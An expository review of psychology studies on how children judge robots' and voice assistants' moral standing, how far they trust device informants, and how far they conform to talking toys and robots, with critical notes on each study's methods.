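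To separate morality from manners, the researchers used a test based on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work. People expect moral rules, unlike manners, to hold everywhere, so the interviewer asked about a faraway country where people put robots in closets all the time. A child passed by objecting to the closet, objecting to it in the other country too, and giving a reason based on fairness or Robovie's welfare. Thirty-one percent of children passed when asked about Robovie, and 74 percent when asked about a person. Since hardly any child doubts that a person can be wronged, the test must miss some children with real moral objections, and 31 percent is probably too low.

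Politeness influenced some children's behavior in the session. Robovie had called the child's shoes orange when they were not, and 58 percent of the children let the mistake pass. When the interviewer asked them why, 37 percent mentioned politeness or awkwardness. One said, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him." This child may have been concerned for Robovie's feelings or simply following the usual manners with a new acquaintance.

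Most children said that a person could own or sell Robovie, but they may still have thought that people could wrong it. People buy and sell dogs and still think it is wrong to hurt them. In a study by Sommer and colleagues (2019), children aged 4 to 10 judged physical harm to a dog and to a child equally wrong, but thought it worse to give away the child. Voting is an even weaker test, since nine-year-olds can't vote but can still be wronged.

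To remove human interests from the question, the interviewer also told a story about aliens who land on an Earth that has robots but no people. The answers changed a great deal. Sixty-three percent said the aliens should not sell Robovie, 72 percent that they should not make it their servant, and 79 percent that they should not crush it for recycling. These children may have thought that Robovie mattered for its own sake. But the aliens would be selling a robot that wasn't theirs, so some children may have objected for that reason instead.

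Kahn and colleagues also sorted the children into four groups with similar answers. The largest group, 29 children, scored high on everything. Another 28 scored high on Robovie's mind and social qualities but only moderately on its moral standing, and 25 scored moderate to low throughout. The remaining eight averaged only 1.6 out of 4 for mind but 10.3 out of 14 for moral standing. The moral score includes the questions about votes and pay, so some of the 28 may have thought that people could wrong Robovie but not that it should vote or be paid.

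The study's main weakness is that Robovie told every child that it was scared and that its treatment was unfair. No comparison group saw it go into the closet quietly, so the results do not show how many children would have objected without hearing its complaints. Children gave fairness as a reason more often for Robovie (35 percent) than for a person (10 percent), perhaps because Robovie had just complained of unfairness.

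The children may also have been pretending. The researchers partly address this by citing Severson's 2010 dissertation. Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Those who attributed feelings or moral qualities to the dinosaur said they were not pretending, whereas the same question revealed that children were pretending about a stuffed dog.

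### A boy, a robot, a bear and a rock

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Madeline Reinecke, Matti Wilks and Paul Bloom, compares robots with a teddy bear. That is a harder comparison than a broom, which few children treat as a friend. The paper reports three experiments with children and one with 156 adults.

In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Another boy, Matt, pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. The children said how much this hurt Drew, whether Matt should get in trouble, and what Drew could do and feel. The adults answered the same questions. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot), with "agency" covering abilities such as planning and self-control:

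| | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought the attack hurt the robot nearly as much as it hurt the boy, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also wanted Matt punished about as much for attacking the robot (2.43) as for attacking the boy (2.58), but much less for attacking the bear (1.56). Even so, they rated how much the bear was hurt at 2.04 out of 3, and when the researchers counted only yes and no answers, the differences in hurt and punishment disappeared. Some of the children were probably answering as if they were inside the story.

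The adults' answers show that wanting an attacker punished reveals little about the victim's moral standing. Adults thought the robot was hurt no more than the bear. Yet compared with an attack on the boy, they wanted only 0.37 points less punishment for an attack on the robot, and 0.93 points less for an attack on the bear. Adults who doubt that a robot can suffer but still want Matt to get in trouble must have another reason, such as the robot's price or what the attack suggests about Matt.

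The next experiment with children therefore included a direct question about whether the attack was okay. Each of the 148 children, aged 5 to 10, answered it for the boy, the robot and the bear. They found attacking the robot more acceptable than attacking the boy, but the gap between the boy and the bear was more than three times as large. Older children distinguished more sharply between the boy and the robot.

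Children's ratings of experience predicted their moral judgments about twice as strongly as their ratings of agency did (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13). This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that children give moral standing to things they think can feel. But part of the link may exist only because children rated the boy high on both feelings and protection and the bear low on both. Reinecke and colleagues also acknowledge that a child who says the attack is not okay may be thinking of the robot's value to somebody else, and that they did not ask children for their reasons.

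Children can say that something is wrong without giving anything up, so the last experiment used tokens that they could exchange for a prize. Each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens and decided separately for a boy, a robot, a bear and a rock how many to give and how many to keep. The only clear differences were that the boy and the robot each got more than the rock. The robot did not get significantly more than the bear. The researchers had expected the boy to get the most, followed by the robot.

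Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock, relative to the boy. Children who attributed more mental life to a recipient gave it slightly more, even after the researchers controlled for the recipient. But some children gave tokens to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching. Generosity is also an imperfect measure of moral standing, because a child can think it wrong to push a robot over and still see no reason to give it tokens for a prize it can't use.

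### What moves the judgement

Some studies change one feature of a robot to see whether children's moral concern for it changes. Chernyak and Gary (2016) compared a robot dog that seemed to move by itself with one that a person operated by remote control. According to Flanagan and colleagues, children aged 5 and 7 attributed more emotions and physical experiences to the autonomous dog and showed more moral concern for it. Concern for the owner's property probably doesn't explain the difference, because the dog is worth the same either way. The result is consistent with the idea that children think a robot can be wronged because they think it can feel, although apparent autonomy might have increased moral concern and the attribution of feelings separately.

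A robot's apparent autonomy also affects how children judge what it does to others. In *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a robot called Robbie destroyed a block tower that a child was supposedly saving for later. Five- and seven-year-olds attributed more psychological qualities to Robbie when it seemed to act on its own than when someone controlled it. This study was about blame, which is different from moral standing, since people can wrong a baby even though they don't blame it for what it does.

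Children's moral concern also depends on the kind of robot. Sommer and colleagues asked participants about putting a box over living things, robots and ordinary objects. According to the summary in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, children's concern for robots fell between their concern for living and non-living things, and it changed with age for animal-like robots but not for humanoid ones. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) studied 120 children who saw a person use a book to hit either a humanoid robot or a virtual character. Most judged that hitting the robot violated a moral obligation, and children were more likely to say this about the robot than about the virtual character. Findings about robots may therefore overstate children's concern for a voice assistant or a chatbot on a screen.

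None of these studies made children weigh a robot against a person. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, came closer by asking Chinese preschoolers whether to press a switch that would steer a vehicle away from some figures and towards others, though the figures in each choice were either all humans or all robots. In one study, the figures had kept or broken conventions such as queuing, and the children rated their decisions about humans and robots as similarly appropriate. In the other, the figures had behaved morally or immorally, and the children thought it more appropriate to save a bad human than a bad robot but did not distinguish between good humans and good robots. This suggests that young children may hold robots and people to the same conventions while giving people more moral weight. The researchers call the contrast suggestive because the difference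 between the two studies was not statistically significant.

### Do habits carry over to people?

Even if nobody can wrong a smart speaker, mistreating one might still be bad for the child. Kahn and colleagues imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old and obeys every order. They worry that the child would get used to having a servant and miss the give and take through which children learn to treat each other fairly. As evidence that such habits can spread, they cite research on violent television and video games, which is indirect at best. Designers could make the robot object, as Robovie did, but then it would be claiming feelings that the researchers think robots do not have.

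Many parents have a milder worry, that children who give orders to Alexa will become rude to people. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether children transfer a way of speaking from a device to a person. The researchers invited 22 children aged 5 to 10 to chat with an animated character on a tablet. A researcher in another location supplied the character's words. The character explained that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. Fourteen children used the word without help the first time the character slowed down, and the others needed one to three reminders.

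Each child then talked to a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, all of whom slowed down without mentioning the word "bungo". Seventeen of the 22 children said it to the second character and 13 of 19 said it to their parent, but only four of 22 said it to the researcher. When parents slowed down again at home within about a day, 11 of 20 children said it.

The word spread easily, but the children used it differently with different listeners. They said it matter-of-factly to the characters, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl told her mother "You're not a robot!" before trying the word on her. With the researcher, most children waited politely through the very slow questions, though some glanced at their parent or tried not to laugh. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children pick up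 phrases from devices quickly but choose when to use them.

That is mildly reassuring about manners, but "bungo" is a nonsense word that nobody minds hearing, and the study did not test whether children transfer rudeness, bossiness or cruelty. It also had no comparison group that learned the word from a person, so it can't show whether a device teaches such habits more or less effectively than a playmate would. The children learned the word deliberately, in a single visit of about 45 minutes. A child who orders Alexa around at home never sees it look hurt, and may practise the habit for years without noticing.

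## Believing what the device says

A child can feel sorry for a robot in a closet and still doubt what it says about coral. In this section, trusting an informant means accepting what it says as true without checking. Children often trust people in this way. For example, an article on OUPblog says that children believe dinosaurs are extinct because reliable people have told them so, not because they have found out for themselves.

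*Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024) distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing what a device says, from social trust, which is confidence that someone means well. Most children at the 2017 MIT playtest said that the devices told the truth, but they may have meant either that the devices were honest or that they were usually right.

Two children at that playtest checked the devices by asking questions they could already answer. Psychologists use the same idea in the standard experiment on children's trust.

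### Two informants and a new word

Selective trust means preferring one informant to another, usually because of past accuracy or apparent expertise. Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman of the University of Michigan tested it with robots and 60 three-year-olds. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes the experiment in detail.

In the experiment, a child watches a video of a woman sitting between two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. She asks them to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets every name right and the other gets every name wrong. The researcher then shows the child an object with no familiar name, such as a plastic blob, and asks which robot the child would ask about it. Finally, each robot gives the object a different name, such as "gobi" or "danu", and the child says which name is right.

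The child has never heard either word, so the robots' past accuracy is the only good reason to prefer one answer. If past accuracy made no difference, children would choose each robot about half the time. With human informants, children from about age four reliably favour the one who has been right, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. They also favour informants who are older, nicer or more familiar.

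Because the child has to pick one of two answers, the experiment shows which informant the child prefers but not how much the child believes that informant. Some researchers therefore give each child a single informant, who is either accurate or inaccurate, and count how often the child accepts the informant's new words.

### Keeping track of mistakes

Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds preferred to learn from the accurate robot. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 47 other three-year-olds and two faceless machines that resembled plastic sea urchins. Each machine spoke in the same robotic voice as the robots after a hand pulled a string. These children noticed which machine had been right, but they did not consistently believe it afterwards.

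Young concludes that evidence of accuracy alone is not enough for children of this age. The comparison does not quite show that, because the machines differed from the robots in several ways at once. They had no face, did not interact with the woman, and spoke only when somebody pulled the string.

Later results suggest that a face is less important. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, studied 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. Each child met one informant (a voice assistant, a robot or a person) that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted accurate voice assistants and robots and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they kept trusting people even after they had been wrong.

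Other researchers have also found that young children give people more credit than machines. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. At every age, the children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. The younger ones trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones treated the two alike. Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, had Canadian children choose between a robot that named things correctly and a person who did not. According to Hoehl and colleagues, three-year-olds trusted the two equally, and five-year-olds preferred the robot whether or not it looked human.

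Real devices are seldom wrong every time. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a reliable partner starts to make mistakes. In the study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played an online game with either a Nao robot or a woman, shown on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the player chose a name, and the game showed whether that name was right.

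The partner gave the right name in the first four rounds and a wrong one in the last four. After each wrong answer, some partners admitted a mistake, some also apologised, and some gloated that they had given the wrong name on purpose. Older children trusted their partner less than younger children and adults did, and they became even more sceptical after the wrong answers. Trust fell fastest when the partner gloated, and children, but not adults, rejected that partner's help outright.

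Older children trusted the robot for longer when it apologised, but an apology from the woman had no such effect. The robot kept giving wrong answers, so its apology gave them no reason to believe the next one. The apology may have worked because it made the robot seem to care about getting things right.

These experiments suggest that by about age four, and sometimes earlier, children pay attention to whether a device has been right. They do not show that children judge devices just as they judge people. A 2021 meta-analysis by Rebecca Stower and others at Jacobs University and Uppsala University examined which factors influence whether children trust robots as teachers (Jacobs University, 2021). Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite it to balance studies in which children used similar strategies with machines and people.

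### Whom to ask and whom to believe

At home, children more often choose between asking a smart speaker and asking a person than hear two devices contradict each other. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, examined this choice in two studies, each with 40 children aged 4 and 5 and 40 aged 7 and 8. In one study, children heard a new voice assistant and a person answer questions and said which they believed. In the other, they chose which to ask.

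Both studies included general facts and personal facts about the experimenter, and the human informant was the experimenter's friend. Older children were more likely to trust the assistant on general facts and the friend on personal ones, and they chose whom to ask in the same way. Younger children distinguished less between the two. In a conference summary, Girouard reported that they trusted the assistant even on personal facts. Children were also more likely to remember answers they believed, so a mistaken belief could last beyond the conversation.

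Having a voice assistant at home did not affect whom the children preferred to ask. The older children may simply have reasoned that a friend is likely to know things about them that a machine has no access to.

Children may also enjoy asking a device questions without believing the answers. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 and 6 to Alexa on an Amazon Echo and to a young woman called Sami. The children saw pictures of three obscure animals and chose whether to ask Alexa or Sami where each one came from. The experimenter then asked both, and their answers always differed. For example, Alexa said tarsiers come from the Philippines and Asia, and Sami said Alaska and Antarctica.

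The children clearly preferred to ask Alexa, but the researchers found no significant preference in whom they believed. The coefficients in their statistical model imply that a typical child asked Alexa about 70 percent of the time and believed it about 60 percent of the time. With only 30 children and three animals, the researchers could easily have missed a modest tendency to believe the device. Sami was in the room, and Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt obliged to side with her.

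In a much larger study, *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that children preferred a voice assistant to a person, both as someone to ask about science and as a source of explanations. They tested 310 children aged 4 to 6, using questions such as how fish breathe underwater. In one experiment, children chose between the voice assistant they knew best and another child. In a second, the alternative was a teacher.

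The researchers also varied the quality of explanations. One informant gave a real reason, for example that a light comes on because the circuit is complete and electricity flows to it. The other gave a circular answer, for example that the light comes on because the switch is on and it gives us light. Children tended to rate the assistant as good at explaining even when its answers were circular, but they were evenly split about a teacher who gave such answers.

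Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a device's explanations, but their results are less clear. In the experiment with the teacher, children who mostly sided with the assistant were more likely to do so when it gave the better explanations. The experimenter asked whose answer the children liked, but a child can like an answer from Alexa without being sure it is true. The assistant was also a familiar device, while the teacher was a picture of a stranger.

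Six-year-olds sided with the teacher more than four-year-olds did, which seems to conflict with Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's finding that trust in voice assistants grows with age. In their study, though, the alternative to the voice assistant was an experimenter's friend. A six-year-old who has started school has good reason to think that teachers know about science, but no particular reason to think that an experimenter's friend does.

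Young people aged 11 to 17 also had high confidence in devices in workshops run by Van Brummelen and colleagues. Both they and their parents trusted Google, Alexa and newspapers more than parents and friends to give correct information. After everyone had learned to program a voice assistant, the young people rated Alexa's correctness at 4.04 out of 5 on average, and the parents rated it at 3.63. Participants explained their trust by citing the assistants' competence, predictability and integrity, but never goodwill, so they seem to have trusted Alexa roughly as people trust a reference book.

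### Does a mind make a device believable?

The teenagers also rated Alexa as more humanlike than their parents did. Seeing a person in the device may have made them trust it more, but teenagers and parents differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from comparing children of about the same age who differ in how much of a mind they see in the same device.

Brink and Wellman asked the three-year-olds in their study whether the robots could think for themselves and choose to move, and whether they could feel pain or fear. Children who credited the robots with more agency, meaning the ability to think and choose, favoured the accurate robot more strongly. They had already summarised their findings this way at a conference, in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018).

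That title suggests a broader effect than the experiment could show. The two robots contradicted each other, so no child could believe both. Children who saw more agency in the robots were better at choosing the one that had been right, but that doesn't mean they would believe whatever a robot says. Seeing agency in the faceless machines made no difference to which one children chose.

Geng and colleagues asked children about agency before testing their trust. The children's beliefs about agency helped to explain how much they trusted voice assistants and people. The researchers mention no such link for robots, although Brink and Wellman had found one. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that children's preferences about whom to ask were unrelated to how much they thought each informant could know. In that study, younger children saw more human qualities in the assistant, but older children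 trusted it more on general facts.

The most direct challenge to the assumption comes from a guessing game in *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), which studied 94 Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes. A partner, either a Nao robot or an adult, guessed first, then the child. Every child played with both partners, on different days.

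The partner guessed correctly until the child had copied three guesses in a row, which the researchers counted as trust. It then guessed wrongly until the child had gone against three guesses in a row, and then correctly again. Each stage lasted at most ten rounds. The researchers converted the number of rounds into a score from 0 to 8, with higher scores for children who started following the partner sooner or stopped later.

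The children attributed fewer mental abilities to the robot than to the adult but followed both about equally. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, scoring 1.83 points higher than five-year-olds and 2.64 points higher than nine-year-olds. After a partner had let them down, children were slower to follow it again than they had been at the start.

The researchers did find a difference in trust between the robot and the adult after they adjusted for whether children understood false beliefs. Three-year-olds then seemed to trust the adult more, by 1.04 points, and seven-year-olds seemed to trust the robot more, by 1.33 points. Neither result is very secure. The researchers report the difference for three-year-olds as significant, but it is only about one and a half times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold. Because every seven- and nine-year-old with a score passed the basic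 false-belief test, the adjustment also partly reflects age.

If children believed a device because they saw a mind in it, they should have followed the adult more. The difference in tasks can partly reconcile the two experiments. A robot that names an object correctly seems to know something, so it makes sense to ask whether it has a mind. The partner in the guessing game had not seen where the doll was and could not know. A child who copied it may only have noticed that its guesses kept being right. Children who understood false beliefs tended to trust both partners less, and Di Dio and colleagues think this is because they realised that the partner was guessing too.

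The kind of mental ability matters as well. Children of every age thought the adult could perceive more than the robot, but only the nine-year-olds attributed more agency, meaning intentions and desires, to the adult. Three-year-olds, the age group Brink and Wellman tested, saw little difference in agency between the two, so their equal trust is compatible with the idea that agency matters. The nine-year-olds are harder to explain, because they gave the adult four more points out of ten for agency but showed no clear sign of following the adult more.

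An experiment that changes what children believe about a robot's mind provides stronger evidence than comparing children who already disagree about it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, who call the earlier evidence mixed, described otherwise identical Nao robots as having different abilities. In a second round with 96 children aged 6 to 9, they also made clear what each robot could not do. These are the average ratings from 0 to 3:

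| The robot can | How smart it is | Wanting to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand, remember and choose | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| Feel happiness, sadness and love | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Feel hunger, pain and tiredness | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| Do none of these things | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Any mental ability made children keener to learn from the robot, even the ability to feel hungry. The difference between 1.51 and 0.99 is hard to justify, since feeling hungry doesn't help a robot name things correctly. Perhaps children find a robot with any human quality more appealing, or they think a robot that can do nothing is broken.

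The researchers then tested belief directly with another 96 children of the same ages. Half heard pairs of robots give different names to new objects. From about age seven and a half, children believed the thinking robot more often than the one with emotions. From eight and a half, they also preferred it to the one with bodily feelings. They had no preference between the robot with emotions and the one with bodily feelings. The other half chose whose example to follow in giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and showed no preference between the thinking robot and the one with emotions.

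So describing a robot's mind can change whether older children believe the robot, but the relevant quality is something like competence. A child who hears that a robot understands and remembers things has a sensible reason to believe what it says, just as they would with a human teacher. This last experiment left out the robot with no mental abilities, so it did not test whether children would believe a robot with feelings more than one with no mind.

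Seeing a device as able to think can strengthen children's trust in it, especially when the task depends on knowledge. Thinking that it has feelings seems to matter much less for whether they believe what it says about facts. Together, these results give little support to the simple idea that children believe a device because they see it as a person. A better test would give the same children both the naming game and the guessing game, with robots that have equally good records but are described differently.

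### When trust goes too far

Overtrust means trusting a device to do more than it can, so whether a child trusts too much depends on the device and the question asked as well as on the child.

Suppose a toy correctly answers 19 out of 20 questions about animals but only 12 out of 20 about multiplication. Ana believes all 40 answers, so she learns one wrong fact about animals and eight wrong multiplication answers. Her trust is nearly right for animals but far too high for multiplication. Ben believes the toy about animals but checks its multiplication on a calculator, so his trust matches its accuracy in each subject. Cleo hears one wrong multiplication answer and stops believing anything the toy says. She avoids Ana's mistakes but rejects 19 correct answers about animals.

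A selective-trust experiment would not reveal Ana's problem. If another toy got only five of the sums right, she might sensibly prefer the one that got 12 right and still end up with eight wrong answers. To detect overtrust, researchers need questions a device cannot answer correctly, or cases in which children can see it has failed.

In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues showed 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents pairs of smart speakers responding to questions that nobody can answer. When asked how many blades of grass sprouted in New York State last year, one speaker gave an exact number in the hundreds of quadrillions, and the other said it did not know because nobody could answer the question precisely. Participants chose which speaker they thought was better.

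Younger children more often preferred the exact answer. From about the age of eight, most children chose the speaker that admitted ignorance when the question was about the future, such as the most popular boys' name in three years' time. They did so consistently for impossible counts only from about ten. When the question had a findable answer, such as the number of keys on a piano, fewer than a quarter of the children's choices favoured "I do not know", so they did not simply prefer modest speakers.

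In earlier research that used similar questions about human experts, children accepted ignorance about numbers sooner than ignorance about the future. With smart speakers, the order was reversed. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a computer to be able to count almost anything but to be no better than a person at predicting the future. As evidence that children see technology as limited in this way, they cite *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025), in which 164 children aged 7 to 10 compared Google with a person.

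Children who used smart speakers were more likely to accept impossible exact answers than those who didn't, particularly at older ages. They may have heard speakers do so many sums correctly that another large number seemed plausible. But the researchers only asked parents whether their children used smart speakers, not what they used them for.

Some children may also have picked the exact answer because it was more satisfying, without believing the number. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don’t trust Alexa* notes that in everyday use too, voice assistants often answer "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or the tooth fairy, which makes them seem less trustworthy to children. A company that wants children to like its toy therefore has a reason to make it answer every question.

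Adults overtrust machines too. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided adults during what seemed to be a real fire, with an alarm and smoke. All of them followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Hoehl and colleagues argue that older children and adults tend to trust information from machines too much, more so than younger children, who are more inclined to see machines as social beings.

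Much of the evidence Hoehl and colleagues give that overtrust grows with age shows only that people increasingly prefer technology as they get older. In one study they cite, five-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine to a human informant, whereas four-year-olds mostly asked the human. Preferring the search engine is not overtrust if it is more likely than the human to be right. On the impossible questions, where believing the exact answer was always a mistake, older children and adults did better than younger children. People may therefore rely more on technology as they get older without becoming more likely to believe nonsense.

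Children's trust in generative AI is harder to study because its mistakes follow no simple pattern. Nearly all the informants in these experiments had scripted answers, and the inaccurate ones were usually wrong every time or for several rounds in a row. A toy with a language model may give nine good answers and then a made-up one in the same cheerful voice. *Deception detection in educational AI* examines misleading generative AI robots, but with Japanese middle-school students, who are older than most children with smart toys.

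Preschoolers who can spot a robot that is always wrong may not notice one wrong answer in ten, especially on a subject they know nothing about. Researchers could test this with a toy that is usually accurate but makes a few errors on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. If children became more careful only about familiar topics, they would be catching individual mistakes without learning that the toy sometimes gives made-up answers.

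## Doing what the toy says and telling it secrets

A child can believe what a toy says about hairbrushes and still refuse to do what it suggests. A child's behaviour can show trust in at least two ways. The child may yield to the toy, by changing an answer or breaking a rule because the toy approves, or confide in it, by telling it something private. Children who yield put the toy's judgement above their own, while those who confide need only expect that telling it will do no harm, so a child could easily do one without the other.

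### A doll that said hitting was OK

Psychologists call it conformity when people change an answer to match someone else's. In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested whether 40 children aged 4 to 10 would conform to the talking doll My Friend Cayla. Cayla looks and sounds like a toddler but can't move or see. It normally speaks a limited number of recorded lines, but in this study a hidden researcher controlled what it said through a phone app.

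Each child first answered five questions alone on a tablet. Two were about moral rules (whether it was OK to tease or hit another child). The other three were about conventions, which a daycare could reasonably change, unlike a rule against hitting. These covered taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare.

Next, 12 children played tic-tac-toe with the doll and 14 played with an adult who had been told to be silly and lose at least half the games. The other 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the five questions again. Those with a partner heard the partner answer each question first. The partner always said the behaviour was OK, but did not argue if the child disagreed.

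The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK", excluding questions a child had first answered "OK". Across all three groups, children switched on 31 percent of the questions about conventions and 15 percent of the moral questions. The table shows the median share of answers that children with each partner seem to have changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large from the group without a partner if the partner had no effect.

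| | With the doll | With the adult |
|---|---|---|
| All five questions | 0.20 (p = 0.048) | 0.40 (p = 0.004) |
| Conventions | 0.33 (p = 0.142) | 0.67 (p = 0.012) |
| Moral rules | 0 (p = 0.033) | 0 (p = 0.208) |

The adult clearly influenced children on conventions but not on moral rules, as earlier research on peer pressure would suggest. The doll had the opposite pattern of influence. Williams and colleagues call this their most surprising result and conclude that the doll directly influenced children's moral judgements.

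The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A median of 0 means that at least seven of the 12 children with the doll changed neither of their moral answers, so the result depends on five children at most. The researchers do not report comparing the doll with the adult directly, and a p-value just under 0.05 for one and well over it for the other does not show that their effects differed. They also ran six tests, and a common correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008. Only the adult's effect on all five questions meets that standard. The doll probably had some influence, weaker than the adult's, but a larger study would have to confirm that it works differently on moral questions.

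### Waiting beside the box

Thirty-one of the children then took a harder test. The researcher gave each child a box with a treat, asked the child not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Eight children waited with the doll, 12 with the adult and 11 alone. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, at first only by mentioning that there was a surprise in the box and finally by telling the child to look inside.

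Six of the 12 children with the adult opened the box, compared with two of the other 19. Out of a possible five minutes, children waited an average of 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult, 4 minutes 53 seconds alone and 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll. Most of the eight children with the doll kept telling it no, and only one admitted wanting to look, while almost half of those with the adult had admitted it by the end.

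Williams and colleagues suggest that some children changed their moral answers to test the doll. One child, whom they call Jamie, disagreed with Cayla about teasing, stared at it, and then agreed with it on the next three questions. Jamie may have been curious about how the doll would react, and no person was there to disapprove. But curiosity should have affected the questions about costumes and snack time just as much.

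The researchers suggest that the doll failed to sway children in the box task because they saw it as a younger child who did not know the rules. A boy they call Casey told Cayla it was being "very naughty", moved the box away from it and reminded it that they had to wait. This explanation fits the doll's toddler voice, but it makes the moral result harder to understand, since a child who thinks the doll needs lessons in behaviour has little reason to follow its opinion on hitting.

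The comparison between the adult and the doll was also unequal, because adults have authority that a toddler doll lacks. The researchers used an adult because they thought it unethical to train a child to mislead other children, and they acknowledge that this weakened the study. In *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013), four-year-olds showed a tendency to say yes only when a human interviewer questioned them in person. A child at the box could reasonably have thought that one adult had the right to relax another's rule. The doll study cannot show whether a playmate would have been any more persuasive than the doll.

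The study shows what a hidden operator can do by speaking through a doll, which is another limit on its findings. A Cayla from a shop could not have answered the tablet's questions on cue or commented on the box every minute. But a toy with a language model could go further than this doll did, because it could respond to the child's objections.

Afterwards, the children who had been with the doll rated its intelligence, truthfulness and lifelikeness on seven-point scales. Their answers covered most of each scale. On lifelikeness, four of ten children chose the end labelled "like a person" and two chose the end labelled "like a doll". The researchers found no correlation between these ratings and conformity. If children yield to a toy because they see it as a person, those who rated the doll as more lifelike should have conformed more. But with only ten or eleven ratings, a correlation would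 have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

One boy, called Avery in the study, never gave in to Cayla and often scolded it for being wrong. He then rated it as always telling the truth, because "She is a very nice doll." Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that children's survey answers can differ from how they really feel and behave. Avery's rating may also contradict his behavior less than it seems to, since a child can think someone is honest but mistaken.

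### Three robots and a line

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but each student first heard several people who were secretly working for Asch give the same wrong answer. The students agreed with the group on 32 percent of these trials. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Nao robots in place of the group.

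The researchers tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school near Plymouth in England. Twenty-one did the task without robots, and 22 sat at a table with the robots and answered last. The robots gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the child for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure.

On those 12 trials, children with the robots made significantly more mistakes than children without them. When children with the robots made a mistake, it matched the robots' answer 74% of the time. Each trial had two wrong answers, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. If the children's other mistakes were random, roughly half of all their mistakes came from following the robots. On the six trials where the robots were right, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the robots had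 not simply distracted the children.

Sixty adults did the same task either alone, with three people, or with three robots. They made more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did. The contrast with the children's results is good evidence that children are more open to pressure from small robots than adults are. It does not show whether robots influence children as much as classmates would, because Vollmer and colleagues did not test children alongside other children who gave wrong answers. Getting several children to act convincingly as fellow participants would have been difficult.

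Vollmer and colleagues interpret the result as normative conformity, in which people know the right answer but say the wrong one to fit in. The alternative is informational conformity, in which people think the others may know better. The researchers did not find out how well the children thought the robots could see. A child who has heard that this is an "eye test", and then hears three robots agree, may start to doubt what she sees. Letting children answer in private would help separate the two explanations, since a child who is only trying to fit in has no reason to give the wrong answer when nobody is listening.

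The robots Snap, Crackle and Pop swayed children on a question of fact, whereas Cayla had limited success with questions about behaviour and almost none with the box task. The studies differed in other ways. Three robots that all agree put more pressure on a child than one doll does. The children in the robot study also answered aloud in front of the robots and the experimenter, while the researcher in the Cayla study had left the room.

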